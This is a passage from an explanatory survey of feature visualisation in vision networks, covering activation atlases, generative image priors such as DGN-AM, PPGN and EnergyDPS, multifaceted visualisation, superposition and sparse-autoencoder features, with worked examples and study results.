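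An atlas leaves out anything missing from the sampled photographs. Its layout depends on the program's settings, and large cells can hide important features. Because each cell shows an average, a cell where half the activations are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4) shows an image for (2, 2), which may match none of them. Placing similar activations together makes this less likely, but a flat map can't preserve every distance.

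### Tissue images and four pathologists

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested whether experts could recognise such images. They added a final classification layer to UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. One dataset had 100,000 image patches from colorectal cancer slides, in nine tissue classes such as fat, muscle and tumour. The other covered eleven types of cancer.

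The researchers made class visualisations by maximising each class's logit over 8,192 steps. For the atlases, they averaged activations from the 14th of UNI's 24 layers over a grid, then optimised an image for each average to minimise the squared distance between the image's activations and that average. Four pathologists independently labelled real patches, class visualisations and atlas images, or marked them as uncertain.

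The main measure was Fleiss' κ, which corrects the pathologists' agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If pairs of pathologists agree on 80% of images and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Images | Classes | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Real patches | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
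| Class visualisations | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Atlas | Sarcoma, lymphoma, melanoma and colorectal cancer | 0.82 |
| Atlas | The same, with colon and rectal cancer separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas | Eleven cancers, related ones merged | 0.37 |
| Atlas | Eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

The pathologists often recognised the class visualisations for fat, lymphocytes, normal colon lining and tumour. They tended to confuse muscle with the connective tissue around a tumour, and these two tissues also look similar on real slides.

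Gustav and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the difficulty of the tissue, not to a fault in the visualisations, because the atlas classes overlapped most where experts also disagreed about real patches. This explains part of the pattern, but the visualisations must also have lost or distorted something, because κ for the nine tissue types fell from 0.75 to 0.31 when the same pathologists looked at class visualisations instead of real patches.

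The classifier identified the eleven cancers with 86% accuracy, yet the pathologists hardly agreed about the atlas images for them. Some of the information that separates these cancers may appear only after layer 14, which the researchers chose after inspecting all 24 layers, and the rest may be in the activations but not visible in the images. The pathologists' labels can't distinguish between these explanations. Even perfect agreement would not show that the classifier relies on the structures the pathologists recognised.

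## What does a learned model of images add, and what does it bring in itself?

The earlier penalties and operations rest on simple assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Researchers have also trained separate networks on large collections of photographs and used them to keep the search among realistic images. The results can look like photographs, but part of what they show may come from the added network. Probability theory describes how the contributions of the added network and the network being studied combine, and the same description covers the simpler penalties.

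### Every penalty acts as an image prior

A search with a regulariser looks for the image with the highest a(x) − λR(x). That image is also the mode, or most probable point, of the distribution

π(x) = exp(a(x) − λR(x)) / Z = exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential function always rises with its argument, so both expressions peak at the same image. The factor exp(−λR(x)) doesn't involve the unit at all. It makes some images more probable than others whatever their activation, so it is an image prior, even if the researcher only meant to remove some noise.

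For an L2 penalty, R(x) = ‖x‖² and the factor is exp(−λ‖x‖²). This is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with variance 1/(2λ) for each pixel value. Draws from it look like coloured static because each value varies independently of its neighbours, which helps explain why L2 decay leaves so much noise in the image. Total variation makes smooth images more probable, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that an overly smooth result may reflect the penalty instead of the unit.

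For the earlier unit with weights 3 and 4, and a penalty of half the squared length,

3x₁ + 4x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²) = 12.5 − ½[(x₁ − 3)² + (x₂ − 4)²]

so π is a Gaussian around (3, 4) with a standard deviation of 1 for each input. Activation maximisation returns the centre, where the activation is 25. Random draws from π also have an average activation of 25, but with a standard deviation of 5.

### Towards the unit, towards realistic images, plus noise

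Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned this reading into an algorithm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class c is proportional to p(x) · p(c|x), where p(x) is the image prior and p(c|x) is the classifier's output. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives a step with separate terms for the two, to which the method adds random noise:

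xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(c|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards the class, the ε₂ term moves it towards realistic images of any kind, and the last term is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε₃. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues propose replacing the class probability for a unit inside the network with a softmax over the units in that unit's layer.

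The rule is a form of Langevin sampling. If both gradient terms have the same small step size and the noise variance is twice that step size, a long run visits images roughly in proportion to their probability. In practice the researchers chose the two step sizes and the noise variance separately because this gave better images, so the results are no longer exact draws from the distribution in Bayes' rule.

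Earlier methods are special cases. Unconstrained activation maximisation sets ε₁ to 1 and the other two coefficients to zero, so it treats all images as equally probable. L2 decay adds a Gaussian prior, with ε₂ = λ. Total variation, blurring and the patch penalty use other hand-designed priors instead. None of these methods adds noise, so each run climbs to a nearby mode.

### A mode can be untypical

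Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 7 × 10⁻²³. Almost every run has about 60 heads, because vastly more sequences have about 60 heads than have 100.

The same thing happens with a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, where each number has mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are zero. But the squared length of a random draw is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so the draw lies about 100 from the centre, and its distance rarely differs from 100 by more than 2. For d dimensions, *A Distributional View* proves that the chance of a draw landing within half the usual distance of the centre is at most exp(−9d/64), which is below 10⁻⁶¹⁰ here. A colour image of 58 × 58 pixels has more than 10,000 values. The mode of a Gaussian prior over such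 images is the average image, and random draws look nothing like it.

An image from activation maximisation can be unrepresentative of the images that normally activate a unit. *A Distributional View* gives an example from the vision model DINOv3. Generated images that activated one feature moderately showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activations would probably conclude that the feature responds to balls and miss its response to courts.

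The Gaussian proof shows that a mode can be untypical, but not that it is for any particular unit. An untypical image is a good answer if the researcher wants to know what excites the unit most, but a poor one if they want to know what usually excites it.

### Searching through a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used one in a method called deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). Its generator, G, had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations of the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet.

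The generator resembles the inversion networks of Dosovitskiy and Brox, but it was trained to match more than the photograph's pixels. The rebuilt image also had to produce activations similar to the photograph's and be classified as real by a discriminator, a network trained at the same time to tell generated images from photographs. Nguyen and colleagues later found that the images became blurrier without the discriminator.

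DGN-AM holds both the generator and the network under study fixed and searches for a code h:

h* = arg maxₕ (a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖)

The search is the usual gradient ascent, except that backpropagation continues from the image through the generator to the code, and each step changes the code instead of the pixels. The program then clips each number in the code to a range based on the codes of real photographs.

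The image has 154,587 values and the code has only 4,096, so the generator can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, which makes fine noise hard to produce. Generators for convolutional layers worked less well and tended to produce repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional layer's code affects only a small region, so the search has to adjust the regions separately without any overall layout.

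The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, although faces came out poorly. However, the researchers had selected for realism by choosing λ, the learning rate and the number of steps according to image quality. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

The images were best for CaffeNet and worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet. Those two networks are deeper, which may have weakened the gradient. The generator was also trained on CaffeNet's activations, which may have made its images worse for other networks. If so, differences between two networks' images might largely reflect how similar each network is to CaffeNet.

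DGN-AM also produced very little variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every run ended with a close-up of a flower or two against a green background. The photographs that most activated the class looked much the same, but other photographs of cardoons were far more varied.

### A denoiser as the prior

DGN-AM has only a crude prior over codes, made up of the length penalty and the clipping. In their follow-up, which they called PPGN after the words "plug and play generative network", Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with one learned from data. They used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from its input. If the noise has variance σ² and the network returns R(x) for an input x, then for small σ

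∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The denoiser's correction thus points towards more probable inputs, as the ε₂ term requires. For example, suppose the data are single numbers from a standard Gaussian, for which the true gradient is −x. With σ² = 0.01, the best estimate of the original value behind a noisy 2 is 2/1.01, or about 1.980. The formula gives −0.0198/0.01 = −1.98, close to the true value of −2.

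Making this work on images took several attempts. A denoiser for pixels modelled photographs badly, and its search moved slowly from one image to another. A denoiser for codes gave images much like those of DGN-AM. The researchers got varied, high-quality images only when they used the generator as part of the denoiser, turning the code into an image and running the image through CaffeNet to get a new code.

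The version that produced the best images was trained without noise, so the formula no longer strictly justifies it. Its search also added almost no noise (ε₃ was 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 1 for ε₁), so it was close to ordinary gradient ascent. The extra variety must therefore have come mainly from the learned prior. For a unit that other researchers had described as a face detector, the images included human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house.

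Raising ε₂ too far made the images generic instead of specific to the class.

### Searching for a prompt

Diffusion models extend denoising to many noise levels. They start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, also takes a text prompt that steers the result.

DiffExplainer (Pennisi et al., 2024) searches for a prompt whose images excite a unit. Its prompts are "soft", meaning they contain lists of numbers that stand in for words but may not correspond to any real ones. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) restricts the search to real words so that people can read the prompt. It adjusts a set of numbers that influence how a language model, BERT, fills the gaps in a sentence. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, the classifier processes the image, and the gradient passes back through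 the whole chain. This gradient is very weak by the time it reaches the numbers, so *DEXTER* also records which words have given the best results so far and trains BERT's output towards them.

To test the prompts, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes. The labelled features belonged to the object in half of the classes and only tended to appear alongside it in the rest. The scores below reflect how many of the 100 images activated the class.

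| Prompt | Accompanying features | Features of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For features of the object, the class name did almost as well as DEXTER. Stable Diffusion can draw a tiger that a classifier will recognise, so we learn very little about the classifier from a good picture of a tiger. DEXTER's search helped more with accompanying features, where it found words that the class name doesn't supply. But the scores varied a lot between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 45.

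Carnemolla and colleagues also started some searches with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and still recovered features of the right class. This is good evidence that the starting words don't determine the result. But Stable Diffusion could still have influenced the results, because every search used it. If it usually generates tigers in long grass, the tigers in the explanation will also be standing in long grass.

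A prompt also limits which images the search can find. *A Distributional View* argues that this matters little for class outputs, which have names, but a lot for units inside a network, which may respond to a texture or shape that is hard to put into words. In the comparison mentioned earlier, DEXTER, the prompt-based method, barely excited a DINOv3 feature, which fits this argument but is only one example.

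### EnergyDPS

*A Distributional View*, which appeared in May 2026, proposes a method without prompts called EnergyDPS, short for energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling. Instead of searching for one best image, it draws samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

where p(x) is the distribution a diffusion model has learned from photographs, and β sets the influence of the unit. Suppose that 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2, and choose β so that exp(β) = 10. The weights become 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so the three groups now make up 32%, 32% and 36% of the samples. The average activation rises from 0.11 to 1.04, yet within each group the images remain as varied as before.

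The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q, measures how far q departs from p. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the q given by the formula above has the smallest divergence from p. This follows from minimising the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) − βa(x) over q. At the minimum, log(q(x)/p(x)) equals βa(x) plus a constant, which is the same formula. The samples therefore stay as close to natural images as the required activation allows.

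Each step of the algorithm works on a partly denoised image xᵢ:

1. The diffusion model predicts the finished image x̂₀ from xᵢ.
2. The program takes the usual denoising step.
3. It computes the unit's activation for x̂₀ and the gradient of that activation with respect to xᵢ.
4. It adds a multiple of this gradient to the image.

The method needs no extra training for a new unit, but it only approximates q. Exact sampling would require the correct adjustment at every noise level. Nobody knows how to compute this efficiently, so the method uses the predicted image to approximate it. In the experiments, the method also switched off the gradient whenever the activation exceeded a set limit. One image took 96 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

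### What six raters thought of the images

*A Distributional View* compares the methods using a convolutional DINOv3 model and 100 random features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The researchers tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four photographs that activated the feature most. The average activations were 16.5 for MACO, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS, so differences in activation are unlikely to explain differences in the ratings.

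Four people and two AI models saw four images at a time without knowing which method had made them. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and rated how clear the shared concept was, from 1 (none visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
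| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Average of the four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages in the paper's summary are 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the results from only the first three people. With the fourth person included, MACO moves ahead of DiffExplainer.

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, and their descriptions of its images agreed slightly more with each other. But its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 points for one person to 2.55 for another, so four people are too few to say how large the advantage is. The ratings also measure only whether a concept is easy to see. If the diffusion model added the same irrelevant object to all four images, the raters would see a clear shared concept and the score would go up.

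### Did it come from the unit or from the prior?

Fel and colleagues think the decisive objection to learned priors is that it is impossible to separate what the network under study contributes to an image from what the generative model contributes. They also left such methods out of their benchmark for MACO, because a generator trained on photographs would automatically do well on scores that rise with resemblance to photographs.

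A learned prior can add things to an image that the unit ignores, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each image is described by two numbers, x₁ for how much lawn mower it contains and x₂ for how much grass. Both follow a standard Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.8 because lawn mowers usually stand on grass. If a unit responds only to the lawn mower, so that a(x) = x₁, the distribution p(x) · exp(βa(x)) has its centre at (β, 0.8β). With β = 2, the centre is (2, 1.6), so the images contain a lot of grass although the unit ignores it. If the two were independent in the prior, the centre would be (2, 0).

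A generator trained on ImageNet almost certainly associates lawn mowers with grass. This weakens the argument by Nguyen and colleagues in the DGN-AM paper that if an image synthesised for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. The argument would be reasonable if the generator had not learned that association.

In one experiment in *A Distributional View*, the researchers added another term to EnergyDPS that rewarded images for matching a description of a great white shark. As they strengthened this term, the content of the images changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A high activation can therefore leave much of an image's content undetermined, and an image prior can supply that content just as the shark term did.

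Evidence also suggests that the prior doesn't determine the images by itself. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and their co-authors trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For one network they cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They made images for all the classes with the same generator, which had learned only from normal photographs. The images for ordinary classes looked normal, while those for altered classes were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurry, matching what the units had learned.

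In another test, they examined why DGN-AM often drew patches of fur instead of a whole dog. They took five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", moved the few photographs with a complete, typical view into new classes, and trained a network on the regrouped photographs. The images for the new classes showed whole buses and cats. The generator could already draw them, but the earlier images lacked them because only 2% of school bus photographs and 3% of tabby photographs in the training data showed such a view.

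These experiments are convincing because the generator stays the same while the unit changes, so any difference between the images must come from the unit. The same reasoning supports EnergyDPS, where the diffusion model's images had an average activation for one feature of about 0.001 without guidance and 16 with it. But such comparisons can't show whether a particular detail, such as the grass, matters to the unit. This prior would add grass to the images for any unit that responds to lawn mowers, whether or not the unit also responds to grass.

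Content missing from an image can be more informative than content that appears in it. DGN-AM produced images without birds for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", even though its generator had learned from a collection with many birds. An association learned by the generator would have tended to add a bird, so the absence of one was a good reason to suspect the captioning network.

A prior can also mislead because of what its generator can't draw. PPGN produced poor images for captions about people or giraffes, which are not ImageNet categories, although it managed alleys and hotel rooms, which aren't either. In *A Distributional View*, replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces lowered one measure of image quality from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. The paper concludes that its images depend on the chosen prior and that a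 narrow prior can distort them.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues accept that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading images, although they were surprised by how many unrealistic images the DGN-AM generator could produce. *A Distributional View* similarly acknowledges that the natural-image prior in EnergyDPS may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs are a likely example. If a unit responds to such a pattern in pictures of dogs, EnergyDPS will probably produce a convincing dog, and nobody looking at it will notice the pattern.

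## Can one image show everything a unit responds to?

Even when everything in a synthetic image comes from the unit and nothing from a prior, the image can leave out much of what excites the unit. Take a unit that outputs the larger of two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

a(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

At (0.2, 0.1), x₁ is larger than x₂, so the gradient is (1, 0). Gradient ascent raises only x₁ and ends at (1, 0.1), where the activation is 1, the highest possible value. The result doesn't show that x₂ alone could activate the unit just as much. If x₁ stands for red peppers and x₂ for green ones, they are two facets of the unit, or distinct kinds of input that activate it.

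Starting from (0.1, 0.2) would lead to the other facet. Random restarts are less reliable when one facet is weaker. For a unit that outputs max(x₁, x₂/2), only a quarter of random starts lead to the x₂ facet, and they end with an activation of 0.5. A researcher who keeps only the strongest image therefore discards the x₂ facet. Facets can also mix within one image, with fragments of a red pepper in one corner and fragments of a green pepper in another.

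### Starting from clusters of photographs

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues used photographs to choose the starting points. For each class output of CaffeNet, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the second fully connected layer.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most, and then to a point on a plane with t-SNE.
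3. Group the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

The images for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shopfront seen from the car park. For units inside the network, the researchers clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. They concluded that units in every layer have several facets, and those in higher layers have more.

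The program always makes ten images, so their number doesn't show how many facets a unit has. If the search starts from an average of 15 green peppers, it starts with a green image and may keep that colour even if it doesn't affect the unit's response. The images also aren't always specific to their unit. CaffeNet classified some of the "grocery store" images as "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store", probably because many photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit.

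### Pushing several images apart

The method in *Feature Visualization* needs no photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each image they compute the Gram matrix of a layer, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ hᵢ(p) · hⱼ(p)

where hᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The diversity term then compares every image a with every other image b, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

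C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Suppose a layer has two channels. One image activates channel 1 on the left, another activates channel 1 equally on the right, and a third activates only channel 2. The first two images have the same Gram matrix, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the penalty is at its maximum. The third image has a cosine similarity of 0 with both. The penalty therefore falls when images activate different channels, but not when a pattern only moves, so the term favours new textures over new layouts.

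Several images of what a unit responds to can correct a reading based on one, as they did for a unit in the middle of Inception V1. The image made without the diversity term contained eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them contained fur. The dataset examples broadly agreed that the unit responds to fur, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

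The term can also create details that have nothing to do with the unit. Give the max unit a third input, x₃, which it ignores. Two copies of (1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 1, but changing one of them to (1, 0, 1) lowers the cosine to 0.71 without lowering the activation. A search that rewards low cosines will therefore increase x₃. Olah and his co-authors saw unrelated eyes appear for this reason. They also found that the images could differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the term produced several types of ball but didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

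If a unit responds strongly to an image that lacks a certain detail, that detail is not essential to the response. A detail that appears in only one image may be a facet of what the unit responds to, or it may be an artefact. Erasing it and measuring the activation again would help to decide which.

### Invariances in early layers

Lower-level units can have facets too. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells, for example, respond to a bar at the right angle almost anywhere in their receptive field. In one model, a complex cell combines several simple cells that prefer stripes in slightly different positions. If the combination is a little uneven, the response stays above 80% of its maximum wherever the stripes lie, but peaks at one position. Activation maximisation tends to find that peak and returns one striped image, just as it would for a simple cell, so the image doesn't show the main difference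 between the two types of cell.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, looked for such tolerances by optimising a batch of images together. They maximised

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min_{i≠j} d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where P is a learned image prior and d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. The last term depends only on the two most similar images. An average distance would be easier to cheat: with six images, three could show the stripes in one position and three in the opposite position, which gives a high average but only two different images. With the minimum, the six images spread out evenly over all positions.

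For each unit in VGG-19, λ was the largest value that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In a layer with 256 units, the term weighted by λ at least doubled the smallest distance between images, and for some units increased it 100-fold. The largest increases may be partly because the images were nearly identical without the term. However, the increases were much smaller in a network with random weights, so VGG-19 learned this tolerance to differences between images.

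Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. Others responded only to a shape in a particular place, such as a circular form in the lower half of the receptive field, but tolerated changes in its colour and size. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the researchers found almost no units that ignored position, although this network was also trained on ImageNet.

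They also noticed that maximising a whole channel, as *Feature Visualization* usually does, can hide the pattern a unit responds to. One unit responded to a circular pattern with rays on one side, but an image optimised to excite the unit at every position looked like a field of edges.

### Units that mix unrelated things

The facets of a "grocery store" unit all relate to grocery stores. But another unit, in Inception V1, responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and its images show all three when the diversity term is used. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and no single phrase describes it well.

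Whether the things a unit responds to seem unrelated depends partly on the viewer. In *SALVE*, the strongest examples for one sparse autoencoder feature of a small classifier were churches and petrol pumps, which seem to have little in common until one notices that the pumps are old and shaped like columns. Suppressing this "tower" feature made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, probably because it had other evidence for them.

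Some units respond to things that are harder to reconcile, such as cats and cars. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors took such units as a sign that neurons may not be the right things to study, and considered directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, instead. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had earlier found random directions as meaningful as single neurons. Olah and his co-authors found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They could mix some concepts by adding neurons, and got a black-and-white mosaic by adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, but they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions in general.

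### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. As long as each feature was rarely present, small networks trained on artificial data stored more features than they had dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose values may be negative, and has to represent three features:

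| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Activation of the cat direction | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for a cat as for a car, so it is polysemantic. The cat direction, 0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2, is positive only for the cat. However, features can interfere when they occur together. If an image contains both a cat and a car, the neurons' values are (1, 0), and the cat direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of images, two or more occur together in only about 3 images out of 10,000, so interference has little effect on the network.

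A cat and a car together double the activation of neuron 1, so activation maximisation favours images that contain both. It favours leaving the car out when maximising the cat direction, because adding a car to a picture of a cat halves that direction's activation.

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them from the layer's activations h. In a common version, an encoder computes a long list z and keeps only its K largest values, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

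z = TopK(W₁(h − b)), ĥ = W₂z + b

Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make ĥ close to h. Because few values are available for each input, the autoencoder reconstructs h best when each value stands for a pattern that often recurs. The same gradient ascent works on each entry of z as on any other unit. In *SALVE*, gradient ascent on one feature started from noise and produced vague circles, then the dimpled texture of golf balls. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a general shift in interpretability from neurons to such features, because neurons are so often polysemantic.

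### Are the features more coherent than neurons?

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require its features to make sense to people, so researchers have to check whether they do. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested this with human ratings. For every layer of a vision transformer, raters saw 640 visualisations of randomly chosen neurons and features, without knowing which were which, and scored each as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). Because the researchers doing the rating might have been biased, they also recruited 16 people from outside the field. Both groups rated features clearly higher than neurons in all layers. Features in the middle layers were rated lower than those in early and late layers, and some represented things that are hard to notice, such as the gap between two objects.

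A pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* supports the same conclusion for synthetic images. It used EnergyDPS to make images for 100 random neurons and 100 random features, and an automated rater scored their clarity. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90, and the rater counted 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features as successes. Both sets of images came from the same prior, so the prior alone can't explain the gap.

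*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored a unit's coherence as the average similarity between pairs of images, measured by a separate vision model, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. For features of CLIP, the best scores reached 1.00, while no neuron scored above about 0.01. To check the score, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of 16 images looked more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score 79% of the time, but only about 56% of the time when the two units' scores were close.

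The best feature's score is a poor guide to the others, since features in CLIP's last layer averaged only 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the type and size of the autoencoder. When similarity was measured with a different vision model, the gap between neurons and features was much smaller, with neurons averaging 0.48 and features 0.54 to 0.62. The neurons' scores were also suspiciously uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 or less in most layers. A neuron that is moderately active on nearly every image will score about the average similarity of the whole collection, regardless of which images activate it most. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects how rarely features are active rather than how coherent they are.

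#### Features that people misread

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested features from six vision transformers and analysed answers from 377 people. Each participant saw a MACO image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps showing where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the table, a click score of 50 corresponds to chance and 100 to the most active spot. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

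| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People did far better than chance for every model, so the features are not arbitrary. But the four newer models, which learned without class labels, all had less interpretable features than ViT-B, a model of the same size. The design may have favoured ViT-B somewhat, because the researchers chose features that mattered for recognising ImageNet classes, a task close to its original training. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but had the lowest click score and agreement on them, so a feature can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it. The study shows that features vary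 in quality, but it doesn't show that neurons are better, because it didn't test any.

#### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, doubt that anyone can yet measure this quality reliably. They trained sparse autoencoders on 27 combinations of three autoencoder types, three vision models and three datasets. The autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the CLIP study's similarity score averaged at most 0.11 for any combination.

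They also adapted an automated test used for language models. One model captions each square of a 4 × 4 grid on each image. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that excite a feature and guesses the concept. It then predicts the activations for ten other images from their captions. The test score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, and it averaged between 0.02 and 0.43. This score didn't correlate with the similarity score, and most standard measures of autoencoder quality didn't correlate with either score.

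Low scores in this test are weak evidence that the features are incoherent, because the captions lose visual detail, which could lower the scores. The check against human judgment was also small, with two features and 14 usable images, and the correlation of 0.62 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The disagreement between measures matters more, because which set of features appears more coherent may depend on the measure. High scores also need careful interpretation, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores for language models could be similar whether or not the model had learned anything.

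#### Neurons that stay coherent

Not all neurons are polysemantic. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons from two separately trained models whose activations are each other's closest match. In vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

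The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each of several hundred neurons and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. In larger models, the answer was "yes" more often for Rosetta neurons and less often for the others. GPT-5.4 saw only the strongest examples, so a neuron whose top images share a feature could still respond to something else at lower activations. But the result suggests that one could find neurons that a single image might describe fairly well by looking for those that reappear in another model.

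## What changes when the input is text or another signal?

Activation maximisation changes an input by small amounts, which text doesn't allow. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020) that a pixel can shift gradually from green to red, but no words lie between "green" and "red".

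A text model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of numbers. Gradient ascent can change an embedding as easily as pixels, but the result usually matches no token. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 between an optimised embedding and that of the nearest real word.

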